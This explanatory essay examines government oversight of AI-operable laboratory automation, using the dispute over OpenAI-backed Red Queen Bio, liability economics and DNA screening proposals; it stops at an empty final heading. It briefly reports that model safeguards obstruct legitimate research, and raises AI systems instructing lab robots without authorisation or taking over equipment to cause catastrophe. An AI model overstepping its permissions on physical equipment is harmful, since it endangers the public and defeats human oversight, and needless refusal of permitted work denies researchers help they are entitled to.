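# Government Oversight of Private Laboratory Equipment That AI Systems Can Operate

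## The equipment and the dispute over Red Queen Bio

Laboratory automation means using software-directed machines to do experiments that people would otherwise do by hand. Drug companies and universities have used such machines for decades, mainly to move liquids faster and more consistently than a technician can. More recently, some private companies have connected the machines to AI systems, chiefly large language models like those behind ChatGPT, which can draft an experiment, process the results and draft the next one. Equipment that helps make vaccines could in some cases help make a pathogen (a virus, bacterium or other agent that causes disease). People who work on biosecurity, the prevention of deliberate or accidental harm from such agents, disagree about how far governments should oversee private firms that combine AI with this equipment.

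In November 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, led an investment in Red Queen Bio, a start-up that aims to build defences against AI-enabled biological weapons. Mikhail Samin, an AI safety advocate, objected that the start-up might be giving AI systems a way to make viruses, and wrote that his only hope was government intervention. The company called his post inaccurate. Knowing what the machines are and how much of the work on them an AI system can do helps in judging the dispute.

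### The machines

The most common of these machines is the liquid-handling robot. It draws up measured volumes of liquid and dispenses them into tubes or into plastic plates with dozens or hundreds of small wells, and it can do this all night. The same hardware can prepare blood samples for a hospital, test batches of food or set up an experiment on a virus.

A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA or RNA, the molecules that carry genetic instructions, to order in the user's own laboratory. Many laboratories instead buy DNA from a commercial supplier, sending the sequence they want as text. The supplier can then do synthesis screening, which means checking the order and the buyer before making anything. It compares the text with known sequences of concern (stretches of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin) and carries out customer verification, confirming who the buyer is and that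 they have a legitimate purpose. When a laboratory uses its own synthesizer, no outside supplier sees the order, so any check has to come from the machine's software or whoever sold the machine.

An automated laboratory combines machines like these with incubators, measuring instruments and robot arms, so that software directs most of the physical steps of an experiment. Ginkgo Bioworks, a US biotechnology company that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs one. In photographs that Michigan Public (2026) published with an NPR report, the robots work inside glass cases, and most do not resemble people.

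Some automated laboratories, called cloud laboratories, sell remote use of their equipment to outside customers. *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025) traces the first ones to the United States and the United Kingdom, followed by others in China, Canada and Singapore. Customers order experiments from a wide menu and control them remotely, increasingly with help from AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that produces text and also takes actions through tools, such as sending instructions to laboratory equipment. Cloud laboratories still seem to be less common than bio-foundries, which are centralised, highly automated plants that perform particular steps in designing and manufacturing biological systems.

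A customer of a cloud laboratory never has to enter the building, so a state or group with a weapons programme could buy the service if it lacked equipment of its own or wanted to hide what it was doing. Brockmann and colleagues think that in most cases this would help with only certain steps of such a programme. They are more concerned that customer checks might not deter a determined buyer who can conceal their identity and purpose, and they note that start-ups often have few staff and no mature compliance function. A laboratory can also use experiment screening, which means reviewing a proposed experiment for biological danger before any machine runs it.

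Specialists use the term dual use for equipment or knowledge that serves both beneficial and harmful ends, and nearly everything described above qualifies. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast about keeping AI from helping people build biological weapons, the biologist Steph Guerra says she hopes AI will speed up the discovery of treatments and lead to cures for cancer and Alzheimer's disease. According to a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, the AI tools that speed up drug discovery and the design of mRNA medicines can also reduce the expertise, time, cost and number of attempts needed to make a weapon. Researchers call the AI's contribution uplift, meaning how much more a person can accomplish with AI help than without it.

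The machines may not add much to that uplift today. *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic*, an essay on biosecurity, doubts that cloud laboratories could unwittingly give an attacker much help, because they can barely do what their paying customers want. Automated liquid handling has improved a great deal, but automated work with the most dangerous pathogens, in the quantities a weapon would require, has not. This is one writer's judgement, and the essay acknowledges that the laboratories will improve.

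Whether the equipment could produce a virus is therefore a weaker test than it sounds, because an ordinary university department's equipment may well be able to. Laboratories differ more in who or what is allowed to instruct the machines, and in whether anyone checks the instructions first.

### Three levels of AI involvement

At the lowest level, the AI system only advises. A scientist asks why an experiment failed or how to improve it, reads the answer and decides what to do. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* reports results on LabWorkBench, which tests how well a model can link changes in a real laboratory protocol (the written instructions for an experiment) to their outcomes. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life-sciences model, scored 63.2%, against 55.8% for the general-purpose GPT-5.5. The test data are proprietary, so according to OpenAI the answers can't have been in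 any model's training data. Keeping the data private also makes it hard for outsiders to check the scores.

An AI agent can do more than give advice. According to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by a non-profit security organisation, a researcher can now give an agent a general direction and have it write, run and correct the code that drives biological design tools. People NTI interviewed complained that model safeguards often interfere with legitimate work. Some had also noticed a pause in the rush to connect language models to outside biological tools, possibly because Anthropic and OpenAI had grown more cautious. The agent work described in the survey happens on a computer, so someone still has to do the experiment.

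At the next level of automation, the AI system designs the experiments, and people approve them or carry them out. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a joint project with Red Queen Bio in which GPT-5 proposed changes to a routine procedure for copying DNA, eight to ten in each of five rounds. Scientists tested each batch and uploaded the measurements, and the best results went into the prompt for the next round. The main reported result, which also appeared in Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025), was a 79-fold gain in efficiency.

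To say that the scientists approved the experiments overstates their role. OpenAI kept the prompts fixed and allowed no human input beyond clarifying questions so that it could credit any new idea to the model. The scientists did the physical work, while GPT-5 made most of the decisions about what to try next. They could presumably have refused to mix something that looked wrong. That is a real safeguard, but it is different from having a person decide in advance that an experiment is a good idea.

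At the highest level, the AI system instructs the machines directly. OpenAI and Ginkgo tried this when they connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory and asked it to improve a method of making protein. Michigan Public compared the instructions for an experiment to a recipe, which scientists had previously written for a robot to follow and which the model now wrote. The laboratory ran more than 30,000 experiments in six months, or about 165 a day. Nobody could assess that many one at a time, so anyone checking them would have to review them in batches or leave the task to software.

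People still had to oversee improvements to the protocol and handle the reagents, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*. Two of Ginkgo's founders, Reshma Shetty and Jason Kelly, told NPR that an experiment still needs a human to set the questions and the constraints. Even so, the trend toward more automation is fairly clear. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading AI developers, writes in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that agents may increasingly coordinate several biological tools across a whole piece of work, from scientific reasoning and planning to laboratory automation.

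### From the launch to the reply

Red Queen Bio grew out of HelixNano, a company that Hannu Rajaniemi and Nikolai Eroshenko have been building since 2016. HelixNano develops treatments from messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries a gene's instructions to the parts of a cell that make proteins. It had also worked with OpenAI on tests of the biological risks of AI. Rajaniemi says the founders created the spin-out after AI models surprised them by producing new laboratory methods. He says they saw that such models could lead to systems that design drugs better than any human, and might also lead to systems that design viruses better than any human, and they believed somebody had to build defences.

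The founders announced the new company on 13 November 2025, with $15 million in seed funding (the first substantial money a start-up raises). Seetharaman (2025), in *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons*, reported for Reuters that OpenAI led the round, joined by Cerberus Ventures, Fifty Years and Halcyon Futures. Some of OpenAI's leaders had a personal interest. Chief executive Sam Altman and board member Nicole Seligman had earlier invested in HelixNano and were to receive shares in Red Queen Bio. Chief strategy officer Jason Kwon had an indirect stake that OpenAI valued at less than $2,500. A spokesperson said that none of them took part in approving the investment, and that OpenAI's chief compliance officer and the board members without a conflict had reviewed it.

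According to TechInformed's *OpenAI leads $15 million seed in Red Queen Bio for AI biosecurity*, the founders planned to map the biological threats that AI makes possible and to prepare medical countermeasures in advance. They planned to use leading AI models, laboratory automation and reinforcement learning, a training method that scores a model's outputs and makes high-scoring ones more likely. Rajaniemi called the idea defensive co-scaling, meaning that biological defences should grow at the same rate as AI capabilities. He added that the firm was a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose alongside profit, and that its governance would put the mission ahead of any single partnership.

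Red Queen Bio's launch announcement brought together AI models, laboratory automation and biological threats, and the company had OpenAI's funding. Some readers of such an announcement will picture a machine that makes viruses when a chatbot instructs it to, and Samin pictured something similar. He had heard about the company at the start of November and, by his own account, had checked with people who knew it well before he wrote about it. On 15 November he shared the announcement on X and called automated virus-producing equipment insane, especially if OpenAI had access to it.

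He hedged his central claim, writing that there was potentially a start-up with equipment that could print any RNA sequence, perhaps including viruses able to infect people, and that the equipment might be on the internet or managed by AI systems. He asked whether people trusted OpenAI with this. The post drew about 497,000 views. Samin later retold the story without the hedge, describing Red Queen Bio as a start-up that automates the development of viruses.

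He also put a list of questions to the company, and says he repeated them several times:

- Does it have equipment that can produce viruses, and is it automating that equipment?
- Is it going to produce any viruses?
- Is it going to design new viruses, for countermeasures or for any other reason, and will it use AI to do so?
- Will OpenAI, or OpenAI's models, have access to equipment or software for developing or producing viruses?

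Rajaniemi responded a few days after the post, saying he wanted to set the record straight. He wrote that Red Queen Bio uses AI to generate countermeasures. It trains a "defender" AI in safe model systems, which are harmless stand-ins for what biologists want to study, and hopes that what the AI learns will carry over to threats to people. He said the founders had concluded before they started that they could do this without increasing the risk, with certain boundaries in place. He added that the company was also very concerned about AI systems having direct control over automated laboratories and DNA synthesis in the future, a concern close to Samin's.

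Rajaniemi and Samin both worry about direct control, but they disagree about whether Red Queen Bio is an example of it. Rajaniemi gave outsiders little information to judge by. He did not say where the boundaries lay, and Samin got no yes-or-no answer to any item on his list.

The company denied Samin's claim that it was working on phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Samin reports the denial and says that nobody has pointed out any other inaccuracy to him. The dispute barely affects his argument, since phages do not make people ill. But if the denial is right, his information about the company's work was less reliable than the tone of his post suggested.

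When Samin copied the text of his X post to a discussion forum, he left out the launch announcement that had been attached to the original. Forum readers saw an alarming description of the company with no mention that its stated purpose was defence. One commenter called the omission misleading, and Samin replied that he had not noticed it and added the announcement. Other commenters thought that a firm under public attack from a stranger has good reason to say little, and that its silence was weak evidence of anything. Samin answered that Red Queen Bio had commented several times but avoided the main questions each time.

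In the same exchange, he said he could see a case for gain-of-function research (research that gives a biological agent new or stronger properties) if people did it responsibly to develop vaccines and similar protections. His conditions were great transparency, strong biological and computer security, and firm limits on which equipment AI models can operate.

### What has come out since

A month after the quarrel, OpenAI published its account of the DNA-copying project. It remains the most informative description of Red Queen Bio's laboratory work, though OpenAI is the company's lead investor and so not a neutral source. OpenAI says it chose a benign experimental system and kept the task narrow because of the biosecurity implications. The account also describes a robot system, built by Red Queen Bio and the firm Robot on Rails, that performs protocols written in plain English. A language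 model turns the sentences into robot actions, a vision system locates the labware, and planning software works out the movements. The partners had it run the standard procedure and one of GPT-5's improved versions. The robot reproduced 89% of the improvement that people got by hand, although its absolute yields were about ten times lower.

This case falls on the border between AI that designs experiments and AI that controls machines. GPT-5 produced text and the robot accepted text, but people chose which protocols to run, so GPT-5 was not operating the robot. Removing those people would seem to require a decision more than new technology. This does not contradict Rajaniemi, who had spoken of boundaries and had placed AI control of laboratories in the future, but it makes that future look fairly near.

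Later announcements have been about antibodies, the proteins the immune system uses to recognise and block invaders. In January 2026 AbTherx (2026), a company that engineers mice to produce human-like antibodies, announced a partnership with Red Queen Bio to find antibodies against targets that Red Queen Bio chooses. *OpenAI-backed Red Queen Bio designs antibodies with AI* (Constantin, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Red Queen Bio had raised $36 million in total by September. The company is starting with bird flu and other influenza viruses, plans its first clinical trials for 2027, and wants to move on to coronaviruses, Ebola-like viruses and relatives of smallpox. Its AI models design candidate antibodies, cells grown in the laboratory produce them for testing, and the test results go back into the models.

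According to Constantin, the company also says that it does no dangerous gain-of-function work and that it does not create or isolate any dangerous pathogen. This is the closest thing to an answer that Samin's questions have received. Constantin's article doesn't define "dangerous". The company might mean only the US government's list of select agents, which are pathogens and toxins that require registration to possess, or it might mean something broader. The statement also does not rule out work with harmless viruses, or designing a virus on a computer without making it. It is reasonable to wonder about computer design because the company set out to map AI-enabled threats.

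Samin says that people close to Red Queen Bio, whom he does not name, have publicly confirmed that the machines it is automating could produce viruses, and that they called such machines normal for a biology laboratory and not too expensive. The claim is plausible. AbTherx's chief executive, Justin Mika, credits Red Queen Bio with proprietary mRNA technology, so Red Queen Bio probably has some means of making RNA, although making RNA for a medicine is far short of making a virus. The robot in OpenAI's account shows that the company has automated something, but the public record does not show whether that includes any of the machines Samin was worried about.

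OpenAI's access to Red Queen Bio's machines is the least clear point in the dispute. Goodwin (2025), the law firm that advised on the seed round, describes Red Queen Bio as a partner of frontier AI laboratories, so some close contact with them is part of its business. In the one project that OpenAI has described in detail, its model's proposals reached the laboratory through human scientists. There is no public evidence that an OpenAI model has ever sent instructions to Red Queen Bio's machines without a person in between, and no public commitment that one never will. Everything known about this comes from the company, its investor, its business partners or its critic, and no regulator or independent auditor appears to have checked any of it.

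## The case for government regulation

Samin called for government intervention in a single sentence. He didn't say what the government should do, or why the company's own caution would not be enough. Economists and biosecurity researchers had already worked out most of the argument he needed, some of it forty years ago. It has four premises:

- If something goes badly wrong, most of the harm falls on people outside the firm.
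- The firm could not pay for that harm.
- Outsiders cannot check what the firm tells them about its precautions.
- Competition rewards firms that skip precautions.

If all of these are true, neither goodwill nor the fear of lawsuits is a strong enough reason to be careful, so a government has to set the level of care itself.

### Why a firm might take too little care

An externality is a cost borne by people who had no say in the decision that caused it. Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, apply the idea to laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens. Their example is a 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, a livestock infection, at Pirbright in England, where poorly maintained drains let the virus out. The government paid for the compulsory slaughter of animals, farmers lost business, and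 shoppers paid more for food. Prosecutors could not seek damages because they could not show that any particular party had been negligent. Farquhar and colleagues describe such arrangements as a hidden subsidy because research institutions have an implied guarantee that someone else will cover the cost of an accident.

That virus infected farm animals. One that spread between people could do far more damage, because pathogens copy themselves. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude AI models, notes in its policy proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, that a small breach can grow into a large one without further action by the attacker.

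A start-up could pay for almost none of this. Red Queen Bio has raised $36 million, while a severe pandemic costs trillions. Lawyers and economists call a party judgment-proof when it lacks the assets to compensate its victims in full. *Liability for accidents*, a survey article by Shavell (2008), an economist at Harvard Law School, explains that such a party has too little reason to reduce risk and too much reason to take up risky activities. Studies of liability for environmental damage have found strong evidence of this effect, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025).

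The premise about checking holds even if everyone at Red Queen Bio is honest. A careful company and a careless one could both publish the statement that they never make dangerous pathogens, and a reader could not tell them apart. Public funding sometimes comes with conditions that require a laboratory to explain itself, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that those conditions bind only the government's grant holders and private funders that choose to cooperate.

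Competition can discourage DNA suppliers from screening orders voluntarily. Gammack, chief executive of the synthetic DNA manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies, makes this case in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. His company screens its orders, as do other members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with a common screening protocol. Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, so a supplier that doesn't screen may win the order instead. Gammack expects that some supplier will eventually put money ahead of screening. A buyer with bad intentions needs only one such supplier to get around everyone else's screening.

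Gammack gives no figures for lost orders, and a company that already screens would gain from a law that made its rivals do the same. Still, the mechanism is believable, and AI developers report something similar. Anthropic used to promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It has since changed that policy, citing a "collective action problem" in which the total risk depends on several companies and one company's restraint does little.

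This premise fits some laboratories better than others. A cloud laboratory that reviews every experiment will probably be slower and more expensive than one that doesn't, so it faces the same pressure as a DNA supplier. Red Queen Bio mainly develops its own medicines, so no customer is comparing its safety checks with a rival's. It still competes for investors and on speed, which may also tempt a company to neglect safety.

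### Lawsuits or rules

Firms already have a legal reason to be careful, because the people they hurt can sue, so the arguments above do not settle the case for regulation. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) proposed four tests for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it might escape being sued, and how much each system costs to run.

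The firm usually knows its own risk better than a regulator does, which counts in favour of liability. A firm that expects to pay for its accidents can fit its precautions to its own circumstances. A regulator who can't see those circumstances has to set one standard for everybody. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, shows that firms with less risk than average then have to spend too much on care, while firms with more risk than average can spend too little. Red Queen Bio knows what is in its freezers and which software can start its robot, but a government department doesn't.

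But governments sometimes know things that firms don't, such as who is trying to obtain a biological weapon. Shavell extends his model to cover this. If firms underestimate a danger that the regulator understands, a rule can correct for their error. Differences in knowledge therefore still give liability some advantage over regulation, but less than it first appears.

**Whether the firm could pay.** In Shavell's model, a firm that cares only about lawsuits weighs the cost of a precaution against its expected payout:

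*expected payout = chance of an accident × chance of being sued × the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets*

A firm can't pay more in damages than it has, and this limit accounts for most of the gap between the harm it risks causing and the damages it can expect to pay. Suppose, using invented figures, that a firm's laboratory has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a pandemic that costs the world $10 trillion. The expected loss to the world is $10 trillion divided by 100,000, or $100 million a year. If the firm is certain to be sued but has only $15 million to lose, the size of Red Queen Bio's first funding round, its expected payout is $15 million divided by 100,000, or $150 a year.

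If the firm could halve the risk by spending $1 million a year on precautions, the world would gain $50 million a year, but the firm's expected payout would fall by only $75. No firm that thought only about liability would spend the money. Raising the firm's assets to $36 million would raise the expected payout to $360. Even a company with $1 trillion to lose would face an expected payout of $10 million, a tenth of the expected harm.

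The $150 measures only how much caution the threat of a lawsuit adds, and firms have other reasons to be careful. The founders of Red Queen Bio would live through the same pandemic as everyone else, could go to prison for some kinds of recklessness, and say they started the company to prevent one. The calculation shows that the public would be relying almost entirely on those other reasons.

A firm that causes an outbreak might escape being sued, because the outbreak may first be noticed far from its source and many victims would never learn where it began. Economists' standard remedy is to raise damages, but this doesn't deter a firm that couldn't pay the original amount. If only half of all responsible parties end up in court, the court should double the damages so that the average firm still expects to pay for all the harm it does. A firm with $15 million that owes $10 trillion would lose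 no more if the damages were doubled.

Pirbright shows that tracing the source may not be enough either. In most cases, a court makes an injurer pay only if it was negligent, meaning less careful than the court thinks it should have been. Courts reserve strict liability, under which the injurer pays however careful it was, mainly for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives. In his 2008 survey, Shavell identifies a gap in the negligence rule. Courts ask how carefully a firm did something, but seldom ask how much of it the firm should have done, or whether it should have done it at all. He mentions research and development as an activity that is hard to judge in this way. The gap matters here because Samin objected to the activity itself, regardless of how carefully the laboratory did it.

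Liability costs less to run than regulation. Shavell cites estimates that lawsuits cost a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim, but those costs arise only after someone is harmed. Regulators cost money every year, and they spend much of it on laboratories that would never have had an accident. Because such accidents are so rare, liability saves a considerable amount, but in the example it gives the firm only a $150 incentive to prevent one.

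Shavell concluded in 1984 that governments should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. In his model it is usually best to combine a regulatory standard with liability, because the threat of a lawsuit pushes the riskier firms to do more than the standard requires, which lets the regulator set the standard a little lower. But liability adds nothing to the standard when firms can pay for only a tiny part of the harm, as is clearly true of a firm with $15 million facing a $10 trillion loss. Compulsory insurance might restore some of the incentive, although Farquhar and colleagues think a global pandemic would be too expensive even for the companies that insure insurers.

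### Who is asking, and for what

On 3 June 2026 two Washington think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), released an open letter to US legislators. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) gives the text and the signatories. They include the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, executives from several DNA manufacturers, and Hannu Rajaniemi and Nikolai Eroshenko, the founders of Red Queen Bio. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher who co-wrote the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*, also signed.

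The signatories ask for a law with two main requirements. Companies that make DNA, RNA or synthesis machines would have to screen both requests and customers before shipping anything. Suppliers would also have to keep records of orders and sequences, so that investigators could trace a threat to its source even if each order had looked harmless on its own. In Shavell's terms, record-keeping raises the chance of catching a culprit, and the signatories expect that knowing this will deter some people.

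The letter calls the evidence on present-day threats from AI "genuinely mixed" and says that the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI. This caution probably helps explain why so many people who usually disagree signed it.

Gammack signed it too, and his own article goes further on enforcement. He wants a single federal standard, backed by audits and penalties, because customers can easily get around differing state laws. He also wants objective rules on who counts as a legitimate customer, since suppliers now sometimes decide this by personal judgement. He asks for better screening software because AI can redesign a sequence so that it keeps a dangerous function without resembling anything in the databases. He supports a bill in Congress that would require suppliers to screen.

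Five months after the letter, the White House issued the 2026 screening policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), it requires everyone who receives federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified suppliers. The policy might therefore not cover a start-up funded by venture capital. The signatories had asked for a law that would bind suppliers regardless of who was buying.

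Anthropic's proposal, also from June 2026, is the broadest of the three. Its first half would require the largest AI developers to test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk, including biological weapons, publish the results and let an independent evaluator examine them. The proposal also sets out options for giving a government agency power to act against unsafe models, from fines to a ban on releasing new models until the developer corrects its violations.

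The second half covers society's defences. Like the letter's signatories, Anthropic wants compulsory screening by DNA suppliers and makers of benchtop synthesizers. It also wants governments to extend enforceable biosafety and biosecurity standards to privately funded research, strengthen the committees that review research inside institutions, and require background checks on people with access to the most dangerous pathogens.

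An AI company gives up little by recommending rules for DNA suppliers and biology laboratories, so the AI executives' support for screening is weaker evidence than it looks. The DNA manufacturers' support is more persuasive because they would have to do the screening. Support from Rajaniemi and Eroshenko, the two men Samin wanted the government to restrain, is perhaps the most persuasive. They have asked the government to regulate part of their supply chain, and as customers they would be screened.

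### The gap between screening and inspection

Not all of these people are allies of Samin. The law that the letter's signatories want would require suppliers to check the DNA that Red Queen Bio orders, and manufacturers to check who is buying their synthesizers. No official would visit the laboratory, and Samin's questions to the company would all go unanswered.

Anthropic's sentence about privately funded research comes closest to what he wanted. An enforceable standard presumably needs someone to enforce it, which might mean inspectors. But Anthropic doesn't mention laboratory inspections, and its framework contains nothing specific about equipment that AI systems can operate. The detailed duties in the first half would not apply to Red Queen Bio either, because it is far too small. They cover only developers whose models take more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train and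 who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

There is a reasonable argument for requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders without also regulating laboratories, even though the four premises seem to apply to both. Harm from a laboratory would also fall on outsiders, and the firm would be no better able to pay for it. But in Shavell's model, regulation works best when the firms it covers are alike, because a single standard then suits most of them. DNA suppliers are fairly alike, since they all receive sequences as text and ship molecules, and a regulator can require them all to compare the text with the same list. The letter's signatories call screening one of the best understood and least disruptive measures available.

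Automated laboratories do very different work. One tests food, another improves a method of making protein, and a third looks for antibodies against bird flu. An inspector would need to know what to look for in each, and nobody in this debate has offered a standard for which machines an AI system may operate and when. Samin's conditions came closest, but he didn't say what the limits on AI-operated equipment should be. The four premises give a reason to write such a standard, but they don't show that a government could write a good one.

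### How likely the harm has to be

All four premises could be true of a laboratory that will never hurt anyone. The argument also depends on the chance of a catastrophe being high enough to justify the cost of preventing it, and this is its weakest point. The $100 million in the example is based on an invented probability. If the chance were 1 in 10 billion, the expected loss would be $1,000 a year, which is too little to justify hiring an inspector.

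If inspecting a laboratory costs $1 million a year and halves its risk of causing the hypothetical $10 trillion pandemic, the inspections are worth their cost when the yearly risk without them is above roughly 1 in 5 million. A laboratory could be very safe by ordinary standards and still exceed that threshold, which explains why the argument appeals to people who think AI-operated laboratories are probably safe.

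Nobody knows which side of that line Red Queen Bio falls on. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey of 46 specialists and 22 forecasters, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities. Those figures cover every human cause, and nobody has a sound way to work out one start-up's share of them. Forecasts for accidents alone are less alarming. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, an analysis of a 2022 forecasting tournament, reports that both specialists and experienced forecasters expected fewer than one laboratory escape that killed 1,000 people or more by 2050. A $10 trillion pandemic would be rarer still, and Red Queen Bio says it doesn't make dangerous pathogens. If that is true, 1 in 100,000 a year looks too high for the chance of an accident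 there causing such a pandemic.

However, this description comes from the company, and no outsider has checked it. The case for gathering more information is therefore stronger than the case for full inspections. Suppose a law required the company to answer Samin's questions in confidence to a government agency, at a cost of $10,000 a year. Even if the chance of the $10 trillion pandemic were only 1 in 10 million, reducing that chance by one per cent would cover the law's cost.

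## The case against state involvement in private biosecurity firms

Some opponents of new laboratory rules are as worried about engineered pathogens as Samin is. They expect anyone planning an attack to ignore the rules, which would still slow down the people building defences. Other opponents think the critics picked the wrong company, or that the medicines lost to delay would outweigh the gain in safety.

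### Defences that need the same tools

A company designing an antibody against an AI-designed virus needs AI models that can work with proteins, and machines to make and test the results. Whoever designs the virus would want much the same tools. *The U.S. Cannot Prevent Every AI Biothreat—But It Can Outpace Them* (Feldman and Feldman, 2025) bases an argument on this overlap. It discusses protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as ChatGPT learned from text. Such a model might propose a protein that binds tightly to human cells, and nobody can reliably tell from the sequence alone whether it is a cancer treatment or part of a deadly pathogen. Software can search a chatbot's answers for dangerous words, but there is no equivalent test for proteins. Anyone can also download many of these models and modify them in private.

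Feldman and Feldman conclude that the United States can't block every dangerous design, so it must be able to design a countermeasure in days and manufacture it in weeks. Shutting the models down would, in their view, weaken the country's defences. Jason Kwon of OpenAI made a similar argument when his company invested in Red Queen Bio. In an interview carried by The Sunday Guardian, he said that one of the best ways to reduce risk is "more technology". On this view, a rule that took AI models or robots away from Red Queen Bio would deprive the public of a defender without hindering attackers.

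Feldman and Feldman give much of the reply in the same article. They think attack is easier than defence because an attacker can start from an existing pathogen, while a treatment has to bind to its target, be safe for people and be practical to manufacture. Most AI-designed candidates fail at least one of those tests. They also say that companies seldom build for emergencies that may never come, so the government has to lead by paying for research and keeping factories on standby. They object to relying on prevention alone and want the state to do more.

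Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the United Kingdom's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

Oversight doesn't have to take tools away from defenders. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI offers to sponsor access to its life-sciences model for developers it trusts to build defences. This is a form of managed access, in which verified users get more capable tools depending on the tool's risk and the user's need. A government could run a similar scheme that gives defenders better tools once they verify their identity.

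The objection is still strong against a ban or a permit for every experiment, because attackers don't apply for permits, but it is weak against asking a defender to tell an official which of its machines an AI system can start.

### Defensive co-scaling and d/acc

Red Queen Bio argues in its launch announcement that defenders need powerful tools because biological risk grows exponentially with AI capabilities and government biodefence budgets can't grow that fast. The founders' answer is defensive co-scaling, which means building their defences on the leading AI models and laboratory automation, so that better models also produce better defences, and tying defence spending to investment in AI. They are borrowing ideas from catastrophic-risk insurance for the funding, and they expect AI investors to refuse to carry an unpriced risk on the scale of COVID.

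The announcement credits an older idea, d/acc, as an inspiration. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, explains it in *d/acc* (2025). The letters stand for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Buterin wants people to speed up technologies that protect more than they harm, without giving central authorities more power. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 that dies out in two months. Buildings already filter their air and pocket testers can detect the virus from a single breath, so the pandemic ends even if only about 60% of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected.

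Rajaniemi departs from d/acc in two ways. He doubts that anyone can build purely defensive capabilities first, because they depend on general ones. He also doubts that decentralisation alone can keep defenders ahead.

An air filter can't make anybody ill, so a government has little reason to inspect a filter factory. A system for designing antibodies, however, uses general-purpose AI models and machines that an attacker could also use. By choosing co-scaling, Red Queen Bio gives up d/acc's best argument for leaving defenders alone, which is that their technology can't be used to cause harm.

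Rajaniemi may well be right about the biology. Moulange, in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, also thinks it is hard to develop defensive technologies first in biology, and he wants someone to plan how to speed up the defenders. A forum post, *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026), argues that nobody can advance biology without also discovering what an attacker needs to know. But if that is true, general progress helps attackers as well.

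Defenders may also fall short if their abilities grow only as fast as attackers' do. If attackers have a twofold advantage today and both sides double their abilities every year, attackers will still have a twofold advantage in ten years. Defenders would have to grow faster to close that gap, but the founders describe co-scaling only as matching attackers' growth.

Neither theory rules out a role for the state. Rajaniemi wants governments to create market incentives for defence. Buterin is warier, because he thinks the central authority is often the source of the danger and expects any government to exempt its own military from safety rules. He would still accept liability rules, including one that holds owners liable for any equipment that an AI system takes over and uses to cause a catastrophe. This would give laboratories a reason to secure their machines. He wants to reach parties with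 enough money to pay damages, which might work for a large cloud-computing company, but a start-up would still be unable to pay.

### Whether a defensive purpose makes a laboratory safer

In the forum debate, one commenter was willing to accept more dual-use risk from a company trying to reduce the danger from AI than from reckless researchers. A regulator could turn that view into an exemption for defensive firms. The exemption would make sense if a defensive purpose made a laboratory safer, but whether it does depends on what goes wrong.

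**Accidents.** A firm's purpose affects its accident risk only by shaping choices such as which materials it uses. Red Queen Bio says it avoids dangerous pathogens. If so, a spill there should do little damage, but the same would be true of a cosmetics company that used the same materials. Other defensive work requires the real pathogen. Foot-and-mouth virus escaped from the laboratories at Pirbright, which studied the disease and made vaccines against it.

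A defensive purpose may make the risk of theft worse. A company that maps the biological threats AI makes possible could end up with a list of the attacks its experts find most worrying, which would be worth stealing. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from the Belfer Center, names insiders among the things that can weaken the physical barriers to misuse. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001.

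**Unauthorised AI action.** The founders of a biosecurity firm choose its purpose, but that purpose does not restrict the instructions its robots will accept. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) notes that it is hard to build guardrails when nobody knows how some AI systems will act. This difficulty is the same whether a laboratory is looking for antibodies or a better detergent.

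An exemption for good intentions would address the risk that worried people least, that a company's leaders would set out to hurt people. A sincere purpose makes that less likely, but hardly anyone had accused Red Queen Bio's founders of wanting to do so.

### Scrutiny of firms that speak up

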